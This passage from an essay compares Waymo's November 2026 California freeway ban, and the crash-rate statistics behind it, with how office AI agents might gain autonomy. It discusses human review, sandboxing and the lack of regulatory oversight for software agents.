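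Waymo had to scale back its driverless service despite good averages. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco, and another tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets, although the order covered only California. It continued testing there with specialists behind the wheel.

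According to Waymo, the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The regulator objected to a recurring error. Similar incidents in May had led to a restriction and a nationwide pause. Waymo made corrections and gradually brought back freeway rides from late July, but the corrections evidently did not work well enough. Because the failures occurred in a recognisable setting, the state could ban freeway driving and leave the rest of the service running. A firm can restrict an agent in the same way if it knows which tasks the agent fails.

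The ban also looks more like a delay than a lasting limit, because it will end once Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. But the standard may rise as the service grows. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that robotaxis would have to become "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. A tenth of the human crash rate would be about 0.41 crashes per million miles. To reach that, Waymo would have to cut its crash rate by another 68%, as large as its current advantage over human drivers.

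Even at this scale, evidence about fatal crashes accumulates slowly. Human driving in the United States results in roughly one death per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident that its rate is lower, Waymo would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death, which is more than it had driven by June. Reimer adds that the software and cars keep changing, so some of those miles may not be representative of today's service.

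### Where the comparison breaks down

Self-driving cars repeat one job millions of times, and there are public records of how well people do it. An office agent may write a contract in the morning and reconcile accounts in the afternoon, and few firms know how often their employees get either wrong. A crash is also much easier to notice than a misleading figure in a report. Evidence of reliability should therefore take longer to build up for office agents than it did for cars.

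Other differences should make the delay shorter. Nobody can review every turn of the wheel before it takes effect, so a car has to be extremely reliable before it can do without a driver. An agent can be useful while it is much less reliable, because somebody can read its draft or test its code before using it. A developer can also put an agent in an environment with backups and no access to live data, whereas nobody can undo a collision. Even Waymo's driverless cars are not completely autonomous, because remote staff help them when they get into difficulty.

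Waymo needed regulators' approval to carry passengers without a driver, and California could withdraw its permission to use freeways within days. Most office software needs no state permit. A firm can usually give an agent access to its accounts without asking anybody, and no public agency sees the agent's mistakes. Waymo also had to equip and maintain every car it added, while a software company can release a new agent to thousands of customers overnight. Software agents could therefore gain autonomy much faster than cars did, including in settings where a regulator who saw their record would have stopped them.
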